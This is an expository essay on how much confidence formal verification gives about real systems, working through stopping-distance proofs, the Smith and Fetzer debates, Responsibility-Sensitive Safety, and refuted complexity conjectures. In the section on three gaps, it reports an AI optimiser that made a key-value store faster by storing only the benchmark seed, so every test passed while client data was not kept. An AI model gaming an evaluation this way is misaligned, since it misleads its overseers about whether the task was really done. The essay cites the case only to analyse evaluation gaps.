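# Formal Verification with Imperfect Assumptions: How Much Confidence a Proof Gives About a Real System

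## What a proof about a system establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a program, chip or computer-controlled machine behaves as its designers require. Engineers write a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, called the model, and a specification of exactly what the system must or must not do. They then prove that every behaviour the model allows meets the specification. The idea is almost as old as the computer. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces it to proofs about small programs by John von Neumann and, in 1948, by Alan Turing. Researchers have since applied it to operating systems, microprocessors and the protocols that protect internet traffic.

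Formal verification proves a theorem about a model of a system. A chip, for example, is usually modeled as a network of perfect switches, although a real chip can overheat. The chip may therefore fail in a way the model leaves out, even if the proof is correct. How much confidence the theorem gives about a real system depends on the conditions that link the model to that system, and few of those conditions hold exactly.

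### Models, specifications and proof checkers

People usually check whether a program works by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, since a tester can only try finitely many inputs for a finite time. A proof about a model of the program covers all the model's behaviours, even when there are infinitely many. In theorem proving, the verifier represents the program by axioms and rules of inference and derives the specification from them. In model checking, the verifier represents the program as a set of states with permitted steps between them, and an algorithm searches those states for a violation of the specification.

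Proofs about real programs are long and dull, so people check them with a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. The checker might have a bug too. The usual answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, is that a checker can be fairly small and so easier to verify than most programs. McCarthy adds that a single checker serves many proofs, which justifies a great deal of human work on it. Even so, every proof relies on a trusted base of things that nobody has proved, such as the checker, the processor, and often the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions.

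### The stopping-distance theorem

A small example from road traffic has all the parts. A vehicle drives in a straight line at speed v towards a standing obstacle. For a reaction time t after the obstacle comes into view, the vehicle keeps its speed. Then it brakes with constant deceleration b until it stops. That is the model. The specification is that the vehicle never reaches the obstacle while still moving. The theorem is that the specification holds whenever the initial gap is at least

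vt + v²/(2b).

The proof takes a few lines. During the reaction time t, the vehicle covers a distance vt. Once it brakes, its speed after s seconds is v − bs, which falls to zero when s = v/b. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers (v/2) × (v/b) = v²/(2b) before it stops. It never moves backwards, so it comes to rest at the furthest point it reaches, vt + v²/(2b) from where it started. With v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), t = 0.5 s and b = 8 m/s², the vehicle travels 10 m before braking and 25 m while braking, so it needs a gap of 35 m.

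No programme of road tests could cover every combination of v, t and b, as these few lines do. But they do so for a very simple vehicle:

| In the model | On a real road |
|---|---|
| The speed is exactly v until braking starts | Speed sensors have errors, and a car gains speed downhill |
| Braking starts t seconds after the obstacle comes into view | A driver looks away, or a camera detects the obstacle late or not at all |
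| Deceleration jumps to b and stays there | Brake pressure takes time to build, and ice or worn tyres reduce grip |
| The initial gap is an exact number | Distance sensors have errors, and may measure from the roof and not the bumper |
| The obstacle stands still | A pedestrian walks, a parked car rolls |
| The vehicle is a point on a straight, level line | Cars have width, skid, and meet bends and slopes |
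| Arithmetic is exact | Computers round numbers |
| The controller brakes as the rule prescribes | Compilers, processors and cables can fail |

Some of these entries matter much more than others. If the value of b is slightly wrong, simple algebra gives the resulting change in the required gap, but if an obstacle rolls towards the car, the theorem no longer applies at all.

### The transfer implication

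In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) give exact definitions for going from a proof on paper to a real cyber-physical system, in which software controls physical equipment. They define a configuration u = (w, e, m, x) with four parts: the real system w, its environment e, a model m used in design, and a collection x of other material from the design stage, such as training data or calibration records.

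An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property that is either true or false of m and x. Mathematicians can settle it without looking at any particular machine. An operational guarantee G is a statement about w and e that observation could show to be false. An assumption A is a condition on the whole configuration, one that can hold and can also fail. The three fit together in one implication, where the sign ⊨ means "satisfies":

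(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

This means that if the model satisfies the guarantee and the assumptions hold, the real system satisfies the guarantee too. For the vehicle, m is the pair of equations for reacting and braking, x might be the track records from which an engineer took the value of b, w is one particular car, and e is the street it is driving on one evening. Ĝ is the stopping-distance theorem, G is the claim that this car will not hit a particular parked van, and the table above is a first attempt at A.

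If an assumption fails, the proof no longer supports G, but G may still be true. For example, a car on a wet road with a gap of 200 m will very probably still stop in time. The proof's support for G also depends on the list of assumptions being complete, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer lists everything in the table except that the obstacle stands still. The theorem is true and every listed assumption can be true, but the car can still hit a van that rolls towards it, and nothing in the proof would reveal the omission.

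The definition also excludes empty assumptions, because an assumption must be able to fail. In their survey of 104 research papers, Li and colleagues left out statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict. Their example of a proper assumption is that there is no "distribution shift", meaning that the data a system receives in use follow the same statistical pattern as the data its designers used to build and calibrate it. Engineers can test this assumption, and if it fails the test, the statistical guarantees that depend on it are no longer justified.

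### Smith: the relation that no proof covers

Forty years earlier, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had argued that proofs do not establish A. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat doubted it, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals.

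Nobody had verified the Thule system, and Smith thought a proof would not have helped. The designers had not foreseen an echo from the moon, so they would have left it out of both the program and its specification, and a proof would have shown only that the two agreed.

Smith's diagram places a model between the computer and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program or a description relates to a model, but Smith wrote that "we have no theory" of how the model relates to the world. A proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible, and Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

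A specification can also fail to express what its author wanted, even when the physical world is barely involved. Smith gives the example of a program that must factor a number C, with the specification that it produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves the program correct, enters 14 hoping to get 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14, which the specification allows. The programmer then adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Ordinary objects are even harder to specify. A buyer might specify a refrigerator's temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but forget to add that it must not weigh a ton or throw projectiles when the door opens.

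Smith thought proofs had some value, because trying to construct one forces people to write out their model in full, and they often find mistakes along the way. But Smith held that people accept programs mainly because the programs have worked for some time where they will be used, and that simulation is no substitute, since a simulator is built from the same sort of model. The claim about simulation seems too strong when engineers have compared the simulator with measurements, though in that case the evidence comes from the measurements. Smith's argument shows that a proof cannot connect the model with the world, but it leaves open whether something else can.

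### Fetzer's impossibility claim and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in "Program Verification: The Very Idea," a 1988 article in *Communications of the ACM*. He concluded that verification cannot, even in principle, guarantee how a running program will perform. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 account of the quarrel for mathematicians, sets out Fetzer's reasoning. An algorithm is an abstract object, and proofs can establish its properties with certainty. But a program running on a machine is part of a complex causal system, and people learn about such systems from experience, which never gives certainty.

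Fetzer's main target was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written in 1969 that programming is an exact science because all the consequences of executing a program can be found by pure deduction from its text. Barwise quoted the sentence too, and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to point out that Hoare had written of executing the program "in any given environment", and that the quotation left out those four words. Barwise answered that the words settled little, since "environment" might mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer's objection applied, but if he meant the description, the proofs were possible, and as useful as the description was accurate.

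The angriest reply was a letter from ten verification researchers, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, arguing that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. Fetzer's response distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to causal systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. Fetzer denied having called verification useless and said the complaint was about people who pursued it in the belief that it guarantees performance. The two sides therefore disagreed less than their tone suggests. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", a line that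 the blogger egdaylight quotes alongside Smith's paper.

Other critics tried to refute the impossibility claim outright. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, uses a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". Every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. This is a valid counterexample, but the guarantee has no practical value. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a device, so that a proof about the program no longer looks like a failed proof about the code. This distinction clarifies the language but leaves open how well the code follows the program.

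The replies that compared verification with the rest of applied mathematics were more useful. In a letter that Barwise reports, W. R. Bevier, M. K. Smith and W. D. Young granted that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the Boolean function it represents. They thought the difference small enough to ignore, and said that anyone who denied the connection between the two would have to give up physics as well. Barwise largely agreed. Theorems about a model correspond to facts about the world to the extent that the model fits. Models of computers are good compared with most models, but models of the people who use a computer and the place where it operates are much worse.

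McCarthy made the same distinction between two kinds of specification, using the example of a program that directs landings at an airport. The program receives requests to land, detects whether the previous aircraft has cleared the runway, and tells pilots to land, follow or slow down. One specification relates only the program's inputs, outputs and stored data, so whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. Another requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on working sensors and radios, obedient pilots, and no aircraft operating outside the system. McCarthy called these specifications "illocutionary" and "perlocutionary", after the philosophers' distinction between telling someone to do something and getting them to do it. Given a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, one could prove that a program that meets the first specification also meets the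 second, and the result would be as good as the theory.

Avra Cohn, who carried out proofs about a British microprocessor called Viper, was worried that its makers were selling it as a verified chip for uses where failure could kill people. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn insists that one can reason logically only about descriptions of devices and intentions, not about the devices and intentions themselves. The Viper work had turned up errors in two of the designers' formal descriptions that were not present in the manufactured chips. Cohn's own first description of the circuit had two line names swapped, and still yielded plausible results. Her theorems also carried conditions, for instance that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction. Advertisements tend to omit such conditions, which a formal statement lists before its conclusion.

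Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, still test its speed, the parts whose correctness the proof assumes, and whether the verified functions are the ones that users expected. In *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (2025), Paulson writes that people test verified code to test the model, and that bugs do not turn up in the verified sections. If that is right, engineers do learn something about the physical machine from the proofs.

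Fetzer's premise that no proof establishes A, which Smith shares, still holds. His conclusion, however, wrongly treats all physical systems alike. A logic gate and an airline pilot are both causal systems, but people know much more about how the gate will behave.

### Three gaps, of which a proof closes one

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) classify the ways an accepted program can still disappoint its stakeholders, the people entitled to judge the result. The requirement gap is the difference between what stakeholders intend and the written requirements, which only approximate that intent. The model gap is the difference between the world in which the program will run and the model of that environment. An evaluator, which may be a test suite, a human reviewer or a proof, checks the program against the requirements in the situations the model includes.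 An evaluation gap exists when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks the requirements in one of those situations.

Their main example is a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values and returns them on request. An AI optimiser had to make one faster. The benchmark generated its test values from a seed, a single starting number, so the optimiser's version kept the seed instead of the values and recomputed them on demand. Throughput rose about sixfold, and every correctness test passed. There was a requirement gap, because the requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply. There was also a model gap, because the test values were predictable and real ones need not be.

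The braking vehicle has all three problems as well. A controller that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag meets the specification, but no passenger would want it. The equations leave out ice, so a proof based on them doesn't cover icy roads. A controller that passes tests at ten speeds may still fail at an eleventh.

If the proof system is sound and the trusted base is correct, a proof establishes that the program meets the requirements in every situation the model admits, including at speeds nobody tested, so no evaluation gap remains. It does not establish that the requirements match what people intended or that the model matches the world. An engineer can enlarge the model, perhaps with an equation for ice, but whether the larger model leaves out something important is again a question about the world. Road trials provide evidence from outside the model, but Krentsel and colleagues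 point out that they cannot cover everything either, since many conditions are too rare, costly or dangerous to try, and the world changes after the trials end.

Their claim that nobody can certify the two outer gaps closed is about open and changing systems. It does not hold for a small enough task, such as their example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Suppose the stakeholders want only that the output be (x + y) mod 256, the remainder when x + y is divided by 256, for every pair of inputs x and y. The requirements can state exactly that, and the model can contain all 65,536 input pairs and the Boolean rules that the circuit follows. The requirements then cover everything the stakeholders want, and the model covers every relevant case. Either a proof or a check of every pair would then close the evaluation gap.

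This result depends largely on how the example is defined. The stakeholders want the sum modulo 256, so 200 + 100 must give 44. If they wanted 300, there would again be a requirement gap. The model matches the world perfectly because the example's world consists of fixed Boolean rules and has no voltages. An engineer who cares about the circuit's speed, power use, or behavior when hot has to add each of these to the requirements and the model, and each addition may open new gaps.

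## Idealisations, approximations, bounds and conjectures

The assumptions behind the stopping-distance theorem are inaccurate in different ways. An engineer may set the reaction time t to zero to simplify the algebra, knowing that no driver or computer reacts instantly. An engineer who writes b = 8 m/s² after a day of brake tests has a slightly wrong figure and knows roughly how large the error is. People may defend both assumptions as "approximately true", but that phrase has a clear meaning only for some kinds of assumption.

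### Five kinds of assumption

An idealisation is an assumption that people adopt for simplicity even though they know it is false, such as that reactions are instant. At 20 m/s, this assumption reduces the required gap from 35 m to 25 m.

An approximation is an inexact value or description, and in the best case its error is known. If the brake tests show that b is within 5% of 8 m/s², the braking distance from 20 m/s is between 23.8 m and 26.3 m.

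The engineer can turn this approximation into an over-approximation by assuming only that b is at least 7.6 m/s². The model then allows every deceleration from 7.6 m/s² upwards, including some that the car can never reach, and a gap of 36.3 m is enough for all of them. If the tests were right, the new assumption is strictly true. However, the car usually leaves more room than it needs.

Statistical assumptions concern patterns over many events. Suppose the brakes reached 7.6 m/s² in 990 of 1,000 test stops. To conclude that they will do so in about 99% of next year's stops, the engineer must assume that those stops will resemble the tests. That assumption could fail in a cold winter, but a single bad stop would not refute it.

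A conjecture is a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted. The stopping-distance theorem doesn't depend on one. But suppose the car also accepts braking commands by radio, and its designers assume that attackers can't forge a digital signature. Their argument will probably depend on the conjecture that some mathematical problem has no fast solution.

Calling an assumption approximately true requires a way to measure how far it is from the truth. The error in the value of b can be measured in metres per second squared, and statisticians can also measure how far next year's stops differ from the tests. A sound over-approximation is simply true, so there is no need to call it approximately true. A conjecture about whether a fast solution exists can't be approximately true, because the solution either exists or does not. Idealisations are the hardest to assess, because a false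 assumption that looks close to the truth can still give a badly wrong answer.

### Norton: when an ideal system misleads

In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of science Norton (2012) defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system under study. He defines an idealisation as a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first.

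One of his examples is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. If k is the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, its speed after t seconds is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

For a body falling from rest through air, with drag deceleration kv, the formula v = gt is an approximation that is nearly right early in the fall. With k = 0.1 per second, it is about 5% too high after one second and 58% too high after ten. The formula becomes an idealisation when someone introduces a second body, falling in a vacuum, for which it is exact.

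Anyone can turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the formula and discarding the ideal system, but Norton shows that the reverse can fail. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Treating the ellipsoid as an infinite cylinder therefore gives the wrong ratio, however long the ellipsoid is.

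Assuming an instant reaction can mislead in the same way. Suppose a controller waits until the gap has shrunk to exactly v²/(2b) and then orders full braking. If the reaction delay t is zero, the vehicle stops just as it touches the obstacle, which meets the specification. With any delay, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2bvt). At 20 m/s, the vehicle hits at 12.6 m/s after a delay of half a second and at 1.8 m/s after a hundredth of a second. The impact speed approaches zero as the delay shrinks, so the ideal vehicle gives a good estimate of the impact speed when the delay is tiny. But every real vehicle has some delay, so with this controller it would hit the obstacle while still moving, even though the ideal vehicle never does.

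An idealisation can be good for one property and useless for another. In Norton's comparison, a clay brick can be used in place of a wooden block to study how the block stacks, but not how it floats.

### Which assumptions researchers state

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 43 concern verification, 36 control, and 25 runtime assurance (checking or correcting a system while it operates). Together, the papers contain 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

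The researchers first marked each passage that stated a guarantee, the conditions it needed, or the consequences if those conditions failed. They looked for the word "assume" and for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to". They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as timing or sensing, and merged or split the tags until the definitions stopped changing. Finally, they grouped the tags into four categories and coded 10–20% of the material twice to check consistency. Because one assumption can have several tags, the shares below are out of the 637 tags assigned rather than the 423 assumptions.

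| Category | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model represents the system and how well it fits; properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Dynamics, limits of brakes and motors, starting state, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensors and perception | 8.5% |

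Sensing and perception account for a small share of the assumptions, although safety often depends on them. A car that fails to detect an obstacle will not brake for it, however good its controller. Yet Li and colleagues found that perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. Papers also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even when the system contained one. Most treated the network as an ordinary mathematical function and omitted its particular weaknesses.

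Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay are an exception because they stated their sensing assumption precisely. They proved a controller safe on the condition that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. An engineer can check that condition against a sensor's records.

Many of the papers also replaced uncertainty with a fixed worst-case bound, which hides how likely the real system is to exceed it. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers report two risks separately, in the form

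Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over runs of the system, and the outer one is over the data engineers happened to collect. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of repeated test campaigns would produce a braking bound that holds in at least 99% of stops. This guarantee still depends on later stops being statistically similar to the tests.

The survey is limited by its hand coding and by one broad tag, for how the model represents the system, which accounts for 35.5% of the total. Li and colleagues accept that this tag may have absorbed assumptions about sensing, perception and neural networks. They also left out research on human interaction, real-time scheduling and security, so the low counts for those subjects partly reflect their choice of papers. An author may also omit an assumption to save space, even though the engineers who build the system check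 it carefully. The 8.5% is therefore a better measure of what researchers write down than of what their proofs need. The categories sort assumptions by subject, so they do not show how many of the 423 were idealisations, sound bounds or guesses.

### A following-distance rule and an icy road

Rules for automated driving show how much can depend on the choice of a bound. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, proposed rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a proof because road tests alone would take too long. They estimated that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes fewer than one death in a billion hours, and start again after any change to its planning software.

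"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" aims to prove that a car following its rules never causes an accident, and that no accidents happen if everyone follows them. It does not promise that a car will never crash, because a car with traffic on every side cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. The proof concerns the car's decisions. It assumes that the hardware and software work, and the paper handles sensor errors with a separate statistical argument.

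The rule for following another car extends the stopping-distance theorem to an obstacle that moves. The follower drives at speed v₁ and the leader at v₂. The leader brakes with a deceleration of at most B. During a response time ρ the follower may still accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes with a deceleration of at least b. The required gap is

v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms give the distance the follower covers before it stops, and the last gives the leader's stopping distance. The rule is an over-approximation, since it is meant to cover every leader that brakes no harder than B and every follower that brakes at least as hard as b.

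Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars stop, and they may collide before then. For example, suppose a follower at 35 m/s reacts after half a second without accelerating, then brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader brakes from 20 m/s at its maximum of 3 m/s². The formula requires a gap of 27.4 m, but the follower gains 35.1 m on the leader before their speeds match, so it would crash if it started 30 m behind, a gap the formula allows. Koopman and colleagues fixed this mathematical omission by adding a condition for a faster follower with better brakes.

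The values of b and B were a harder problem. A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip the road, and grip depends on the tyres, the surface and the weight pressing down. On a downhill slope with angle θ and friction coefficient μ, the greatest possible deceleration is about g(μ cos θ − sin θ). On a very slippery 10% slope with μ = 0.1, the two terms cancel and the car cannot stop at any distance. A car that is turning has even less grip left for braking.

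A limit on the leader's braking can also fail, because drivers fit better tyres and a boulder falling onto the road can stop a car faster than any brakes. Koopman and colleagues list other surprises, including a spill of slime eels, a car that cuts in, and a leader that slides backwards down an icy hill.

They calculated the required gap for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second and a follower that may accelerate at up to 0.3g. Some of their results, in metres, are:

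| | Follower brakes at 0.05g or more | Follower brakes at 0.3g or more | Follower brakes at 0.6g or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes at up to 0.5g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| Leader brakes at up to 1g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| No limit on the leader | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

A single bound for all these conditions requires a gap of 727 m between the cars, which other drivers would not tolerate on a dry summer road. With a gap of 40.5 m, the car is usable and the theorem is valid, but its assumption holds only most of the time. Koopman and colleagues object that choosing a "worst case" of this sort "simply buries the problem", because the theorem looks certain while nobody has estimated how often its assumption fails.

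Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, each with its own bounds and its own proof. The car estimates which set it is in and keeps the distance required for that set. Near a bridge in freezing weather, for example, it would switch to the rules for ice before detecting any. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right set, which engineers can study using weather data, maps and occasional brake tests. This is an improvement because it separates what the proof establishes from what someone still has to estimate. But they left the mathematics of switching to later work, so their proposal does not yet give a probability of being wrong.

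Intel, which owned Mobileye, the company that proposed the rules, funded the critical study and employed Jack Weast, one of its three authors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already written that companies and regulators should settle the rules' numerical values together. A regulator can decide how much risk the public will accept, but the assumption will still fail on a road with less grip than the agreed minimum. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, lists later work that extends them to uncertain perception.

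### Theorems that depend on a false conjecture

Computer scientists can seldom prove that a problem has no fast algorithm, so they usually assume that one problem is hard and then prove that others must be hard too. Many have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem whose input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a given value, and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

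Much of the evidence for conjectures like this is that many able people have failed to refute them. The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) calls these failures worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". In an earlier post, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the blog's co-author Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which implies the ordinary one, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. According to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams had long doubted the strong hypothesis.

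In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time whose main factor is

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

For large n, this exponent is smaller than cn for any positive constant c, so the hypothesis and its strong version are both false.

One theorem that had assumed the hypothesis concerns cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other. The theorem is that if the hypothesis is true, nobody can find a clique of k points among n much faster than by checking every set of k points. The proof is still valid even though the hypothesis is false, because it only establishes what follows if the hypothesis is true. But the theorem no longer gives a reason to believe that finding cliques is this hard. As Fortnow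 points out, it may still be.

Looking for a weaker statement that might be true as it stands is more accurate than calling the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) approximately true because the new exponent is only slightly smaller than n. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) went back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It excludes algorithms that reduce the exponent to a fixed lower power of n, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms do not achieve that, so this hypothesis remains open.

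Brunner and colleagues then showed that many of the old results still hold with slightly weaker bounds. One example is finding a round trip that visits every point once in a network with no crossing lines. The old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is weaker, rules out exponents of n^(1/2 − ε) for every fixed ε > 0. Some finer results are lost because it is too weak to separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor.

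Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovered some of those finer results from another conjecture about the difficulty of finding cliques. Molter proved seven new lower bounds from it, six of which match the old exponent with an extra technical condition. Both papers replace a false assumption with unproved ones, but this is still progress because both conjectures follow from known stronger hypotheses and have survived the new algorithms.

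The refutation also has little effect on anyone who solves 3-SAT problems today. The hypothesis describes how running time grows as n increases without limit, not how long any particular problem takes. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this kind give no speedup on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, which is more than any computer could store.

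### Conjectures that protect real data

A typical security proof in cryptography shows that anyone who can break a scheme can also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. If the problem is easier than they believe, the scheme can be insecure even though the proof is correct. The problem also has to be hard at the key length a real system uses. A conjecture about how fast the difficulty grows with key length doesn't settle this, since it could be true even if the keys in use are too short, or turn out to be false while they are still safe.

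Experts sometimes misjudge this. In July 2026, researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack did not affect any system in use.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported a more serious case. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot tell which assumptions failed or which security proofs relied on them.

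The companies also wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Unlike ice on a road, which a sensor may detect, a mathematical weakness affects every system that uses the algorithm from the day it is installed, and no measurement of the system's surroundings would reveal it. Users can fix it only by replacing the algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The new standards use different mathematics, but their security also depends on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

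## When a small error in an assumption does small harm

The stopping-distance theorem implies that a car with a reaction time of half a second and a braking deceleration of exactly 8 m/s² needs 35 m to stop from 20 m/s. If a new measurement puts the deceleration at 7.9 m/s², the premise is false and the theorem no longer applies to this car. Most engineers would reasonably expect the car to stop slightly past 35 m, but that is a separate mathematical claim and needs a second theorem.

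In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem wrote that a deduction is useful to a physicist only if someone also proves that its conclusion "remains approximately exact" when its premise "is only approximately true". Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, explains the reasoning with a thermometer that is accurate only to 0.2 °C. A reading of 10 °C fits a true temperature of 9.99 °C or 10.01 °C equally well, so a prediction is usable only if all the temperatures that fit the reading lead to the same observable result.

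Fletcher extends this requirement from measurements to whole models. A person may infer that the world has some property of a model only if all sufficiently similar models also have it. Which models count as similar depends on the accuracy of the instruments, what else people know, and the purpose of the inquiry. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since all the similar models might omit the same relevant factor, such as the rolling van.

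### The stopping theorem with weaker brakes

For the stopping theorem, a few lines of algebra give the effect of a wrong value of b. Suppose the real deceleration is smaller than b by a fraction δ, so that it equals (1 − δ)b. Braking over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by twice the deceleration times s. Over the distance v²/(2b) that the theorem allows, the reduction is (1 − δ)v². That leaves δv², so the car reaches the obstacle at a speed of

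v√δ.

If the brakes are 10% weaker than assumed, the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. An error of 1% still gives an impact at 2 m/s. To keep the impact below 0.5 m/s, the engineer would have to know the braking deceleration b to within 0.005 m/s², which is not feasible for a real car on a real road.

Small errors matter more than people expect because the impact speed is proportional to the square root of the error, so dividing the error by 100 divides the speed only by 10. The remaining kinetic energy, which depends on the square of the speed, is proportional to the error itself, so brakes that are 10% too weak leave the car with 10% of its original energy. The car would have needed another 2.8 m to stop, and that distance is also roughly proportional to the error when the error is small. The specification, however, requires that the car never reach the obstacle while moving,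 so any shortfall in braking violates it. Whether a small error does small harm therefore depends on how one measures the harm.

### Proving the theorem for a range of values

The remedy is an over-approximation, in which the engineer assumes only a minimum deceleration. The required gaps from 20 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second, are:

| Decelerations the proof covers | Required gap |
|---|---|
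| Exactly 8 m/s² | 35.0 m |
| 7.92 m/s² or more (up to 1% weaker) | 35.3 m |
| 7.2 m/s² or more (up to 10% weaker) | 37.8 m |
| 6.4 m/s² or more (up to 20% weaker) | 41.3 m |
| 4 m/s² or more (up to 50% weaker) | 60.0 m |
| 1 m/s² or more (close to the grip of ice) | 210.0 m |

Protecting against a 10% error adds less than 3 m to the gap, which is worthwhile to avoid an impact at 23 km/h, but allowing for ice makes the gap six times as long.

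The assumed speed and reaction time can also be wrong. Near the original figures, an extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 2 m to the required gap, and an extra 1 m/s of speed adds about 3 m. The required gap increases with speed and reaction time and decreases with braking strength, so it is largest with the highest speed, the slowest reaction and the weakest brakes. If the speed is at most 21 m/s, the reaction time at most 0.6 s and the deceleration at least 7.2 m/s², a gap of about 43.2 m is enough for every combination.

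This works because the worst case lies at a corner of the range, where it is easy to find. In a more complicated machine, the worst case may lie in the middle of the range or change from moment to moment. Engineers then need a general way to measure how far a behaviour is from violating the specification.

### Margins

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about quantities that change over time. Its formulas start from conditions of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state of the system and h is a function that returns a number. Engineers combine these conditions with "and", "not", "always between times a and b" and "eventually between times a and b".

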